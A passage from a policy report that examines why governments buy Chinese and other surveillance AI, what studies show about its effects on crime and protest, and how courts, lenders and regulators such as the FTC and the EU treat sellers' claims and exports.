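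Bulelani Jili spent 14 months doing fieldwork in Nairobi to find out why Kenya adopted these tools. Jili's *The Coded Gaze* describes the purchases as part of a wider transfer of state functions to companies such as Huawei, by a state trying to make up for its limited capacity. *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, likewise argues that African demand drives the trade, along with Chinese diplomacy and corporate ambition. If Kenya was mainly buying the ability to run a modern police service, the crime figure was only one reason for the purchase. A fair evaluation would also count faster dispatch as a benefit and dependence on the supplier as a drawback.

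The adoption data also reflect demand for crime control. Greitens's team found that at least 80 countries adopted Chinese policing platforms between 2008 and 2019, and that countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to do so. The level of democracy was only weakly related to adoption, and CSIS found that a country's income predicted whether it bought Huawei's system about as well as its freedom rating did. Greitens reports that Huawei varied its marketing by region, stressing extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

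Political unrest seems to affect when some countries buy surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues compared each country's purchases in calm and turbulent years. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. That is a large effect, since the average country in this group made about one such purchase every six years, but the estimates are imprecise and some only just rule out no effect. The researchers found no such pattern in mature democracies, or for AI bought from the United States.

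This is consistent with Greitens. High crime may make a country a likely customer, while unrest determines when it buys. But riots and ordinary crime may also rise together, and the study controls for trade, national income and country trends but not crime rates. Some governments that bought systems in years of unrest may have been worried about crime as well as protest.

Cheap loans look less important as a motive. China's Export-Import Bank was to lend 94% of the cost of the planned Philippine system (19.11 billion of 20.31 billion pesos). But Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Credit may therefore mostly help governments pay for something they already want, although a loan for one camera contract could easily be too small to show up in a measure of a country's total aid.

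Prestige is harder to measure. Gagliardone (2020) writes that Huawei and ZTE used perceptions of Chinese technology to market safe city systems in African capitals, but nobody seems to have tested how much this influenced buyers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

China is the best place to test whether governments buy facial recognition for political control, because its government publishes a large database of police contracts. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used an automated news database to find 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They linked these to 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies had given to facial recognition companies, and compared prefectures (large administrative areas) quarter by quarter.

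When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face matching rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A place could have both more unrest and more purchases for some other reason, such as rapid growth, so the researchers used weather as an instrument. From 18 weather measures, an algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted where unrest would break out on days when it was also breaking out elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted by the weather still led to more purchases, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

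It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. The places that buy the most software are the ones with the most unrest, so a simple comparison would make face matching look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how strongly each place reacted to weather that favours unrest. Leaving out their other terms, the model is

unrest = b · W − c · W · A

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is the amount of face matching that local police had bought by the previous quarter, both in standard deviations from the average. They estimated b at 0.92 and c at 0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of software, a one-unit improvement in the weather for unrest therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one unit more software, it raises unrest by 0.69, or about a quarter less. The 95% range is wide, from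 almost no reduction to about a half.

High-resolution cameras alone had no such effect, but a one-unit rise in the combined measure of cameras and software cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Face matching bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. That counts against the idea that richer or better-run prefectures simply had more software and less unrest.

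Unlike the weather, the amount of software police buy does not vary by chance, and police who buy a lot of face matching may also pay more informers or detain more activists. The researchers checked some of these possibilities, including police hiring and officials' hopes of promotion, and the result held, but they could not check everything. Their measure of unrest also comes from news reports, so it would fall if surveillance frightened witnesses away from journalists.

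A paper presented in August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from China and linked them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, while camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the densest clusters of cameras, and there were signs that some had moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away, much like the property crime around Ecuador's cameras.

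The evidence that face matching suppresses protest in China is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces ordinary crime anywhere. A likely reason is that protests have organisers, whom police can identify and visit beforehand. Most street thefts have no organiser, and the thief may not be on any list. Milan's software also worked best where police were looking for a few people who were likely to offend again.

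### Would it suppress protest in importing countries?

Chinese police have resources that most foreign buyers lack. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a facial recognition system that covered at least 30 million people. A police force with a few thousand photographs could use the same software to find known activists, but not to identify most people in a crowd. China also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. Even in China, protests over land, wages and corruption continue, and protests against the COVID lockdowns spread across the country in 2022.

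The Chinese result still matters to foreign buyers because some of the products on the world market come from companies that grew by helping police with unrest. Companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest.

Evidence from the importing countries is weaker. In their trade study, Beraja and colleagues found that election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They think both probably resulted from governments moving towards more control, rather than the purchases causing the decline. Only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, against five of the 23 lighter ones, but a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

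Political scientists have also compared countries before and after they received Huawei technology, using records of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient without the technology. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring increased by 20% to 25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Arrests for online posts increased by about 10% of that gap. Democracies showed no consistent change.

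This study is the most direct cross-country evidence on repression, but its outcomes are expert ratings. It also cannot isolate the effect of street cameras, because the projects were mostly communications equipment of many kinds. Gagliardone had earlier concluded from trends and case studies in Africa that more Chinese finance did not make recipient governments more authoritarian. The later study has a stronger design because it estimates what would have happened without the projects. But the two studies measure different things, because a government can censor more of the internet without becoming a different type of regime.

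The evidence of misuse is clearer in individual cases. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, mainly through phones and messages. According to Shinn's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (2026), the IDS study found a chilling effect on citizens and journalists. None of this shows that the systems fail to reduce crime. As Greitens points out, better surveillance could both make streets safer and help a government repress its opponents.

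### Weighing intrusion against an unknown benefit

Many constitutions allow a government to restrict privacy only if the restriction is proportionate to its purpose. Kenya's 2010 constitution, for example, requires courts to consider how important the purpose is, how far the restriction goes and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same purpose. Judges who apply this test to a camera network need to know how much crime it prevents and how much an alternative, such as more patrols, would prevent.

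Courts usually have evidence of the intrusion but not of the benefit. Before it paused facial recognition, Essex Police scanned about 21,600 faces for every arrest, which gives a court some idea of the intrusion, but nobody knows how many crimes those arrests prevented. A court can't fully compare cameras with alternatives such as extra patrols either, because few forces have tested both against the same baseline.

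Judges can still treat a failure to measure the benefit as a failure to justify the intrusion, since the government had the data and the chance to collect more. They can also rule on other grounds, as in Buenos Aires, where thousands of searches broke the law regardless of how many fugitives the system had caught. Or they can allow the system for a fixed period on condition that somebody evaluates it, but by the end of that period the city will have trained its staff and paid for the equipment, which makes it harder to refuse an extension.

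Good measurement would not settle every case, but it would limit the remaining disagreement to values. Two courts could agree that cameras prevent 13% of thefts and that police used them to follow journalists, and still disagree about whether to keep the cameras.

### Paying for results

The Philippine targets show that a seller will sometimes accept a modest target in writing. Testing whether the system met it would have been affordable. Under the assumptions in the earlier trial calculation (10 robberies a year per site and a variance of 30), detecting a 15% cut takes about 209 sites with cameras and 209 without. The system was to cost close to US$400 million for 12,000 cameras, or about US$33,000 per camera including the rest of the system. Cameras for 209 sites would therefore cost about US$7 million, less than 2% of the total, although the city would also need part of the command centre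 before the trial could start.

Buying in stages is most valuable when officials are unsure whether a system will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a US$400 million system has a 50% chance of producing US$600 million in benefits and a 50% chance of producing none. Buying it immediately loses US$100 million on average. If the city first spends US$10 million on a trial that gives the right answer, and buys only if the system works, it gains US$90 million on average. A real trial will sometimes give the wrong answer, which reduces the gain, but it would have to be wrong very often for buying without a trial to be the better choice.

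This arithmetic will not persuade a minister who wants the control room open before an election. Trial results that arrive a year later are of no use to that minister and may be embarrassing. The demand for a trial has to come from an institution that bears the cost if the system fails, such as a finance ministry or a parliament that must approve the loan.

Lenders could insist on evaluation, but they have little financial reason to, because the borrowing government owes the money whether or not crime falls. A lender that cares about results could release the last part of the loan only after an independent evaluator publishes a report, whatever the finding.

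### The law on sellers' claims and exports

American consumer-protection law comes closest to regulating what sellers promise. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, which makes AI weapon scanners, of falsely advertising that they detected all weapons and ignored harmless belongings. The settlement barred unsupported claims about detection and let some schools cancel their contracts. A week later, the FTC announced a similar case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The company agreed to back claims about accuracy and bias with competent and reliable testing. If the same standard applied to crime claims, sellers would presumably need a comparison group before advertising a 46% cut.

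The FTC's orders against Evolv and IntelliVision bind only those two companies. The FTC can act against deception in foreign trade if important conduct took place in the United States or harm there was foreseeable, so it could perhaps pursue an American company's claims to a foreign city. It could rarely act on a Chinese company's claims to an African ministry. The FTC can withdraw an order, as it did in December 2025 with one against Rytr, an AI writing service, so a buyer should check that the two orders still stand before relying on them.

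The European Union's export rules address misuse but don't assess whether a product works. Under its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, authorities can require a licence for surveillance technology outside the standard control list if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance through information or telecommunications systems. The European Commission's 2024 guidance excludes ordinary video surveillance of public places from that definition and leaves facial recognition to case-by-case assessment. Visible street cameras, the part of a safe city system with the best evidence of reducing crime, therefore need no licence under this rule.

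The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, and to systems whose output is used there. A European company that sells police software to Nairobi for use in Nairobi meets neither condition. The European Parliament had proposed covering European companies that sell banned systems abroad, but the final text left this out. The Act's requirements for high-risk police systems cover matters such as accuracy and human oversight, but not the effect on crime. The EU began revising the Act's timetable in late 2025, so sellers and buyers need the current text to know which duties already apply.

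Tighter export rules are one possible answer. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compare the harm that surveillance AI can do to civil liberties with pollution, which also harms people outside the sale, and argue for regulating the trade. But controls by one exporting country would probably move some sales to another, because buyers can switch suppliers. Of the 23 American companies in the trade study, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had stopped some sales to governments or police. Elections also got worse in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise than the one for Chinese products.

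### The case against strict demands for proof

Officials in a poor city with a lot of violent crime may find these demands for evidence unreasonable. Residents want protection now, and several good studies find that cameras reduce crime. Greitens notes that many leaders who buy these systems care most about urgent problems such as violence. If they had to wait for a local trial of every measure, they would do very little, and cities aren't expected to have randomised evidence before they repair street lights.

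This argument is strong for ordinary cameras. After decades of controlled studies, it is reasonable to expect a well-placed and maintained camera to reduce property crime modestly. A city can act on that expectation and measure the results as it goes, especially if it starts with car parks or busy streets and sets aside money for repairs. The argument is weaker for violence, which cameras clearly reduced in Medellín but in few other places.

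Urgency also doesn't show that cameras are the best use of the money. Kenya's contract cost about US$165 million. Suppose the system lasts ten years and prevents 13% of the roughly 10,000 crimes a year that police in Nairobi and Mombasa recorded before it arrived. Each prevented crime then costs about US$12,400, or three times what Uruguay spends per reported crime. If the police record only one crime in five, the cost falls to about US$2,500, which looks reasonable. Faster dispatch would make the system better value than this estimate suggests, but its limited coverage, mostly downtown Nairobi, would make it worse. Nobody can say whether the purchase was good value without knowing how much crime goes unrecorded, and a city could run a victim survey to find that out before signing a contract.

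The case for waiting is much stronger for face matching and crime prediction, because their benefits against street crime are less certain and they are the parts most open to political misuse. A government can leave them out of the first contract and still get the cameras, radios and dispatch centre. If a later trial shows that the software helps, the city can add it to the existing cameras. Removing a national database of faces after a change of government would be much harder.
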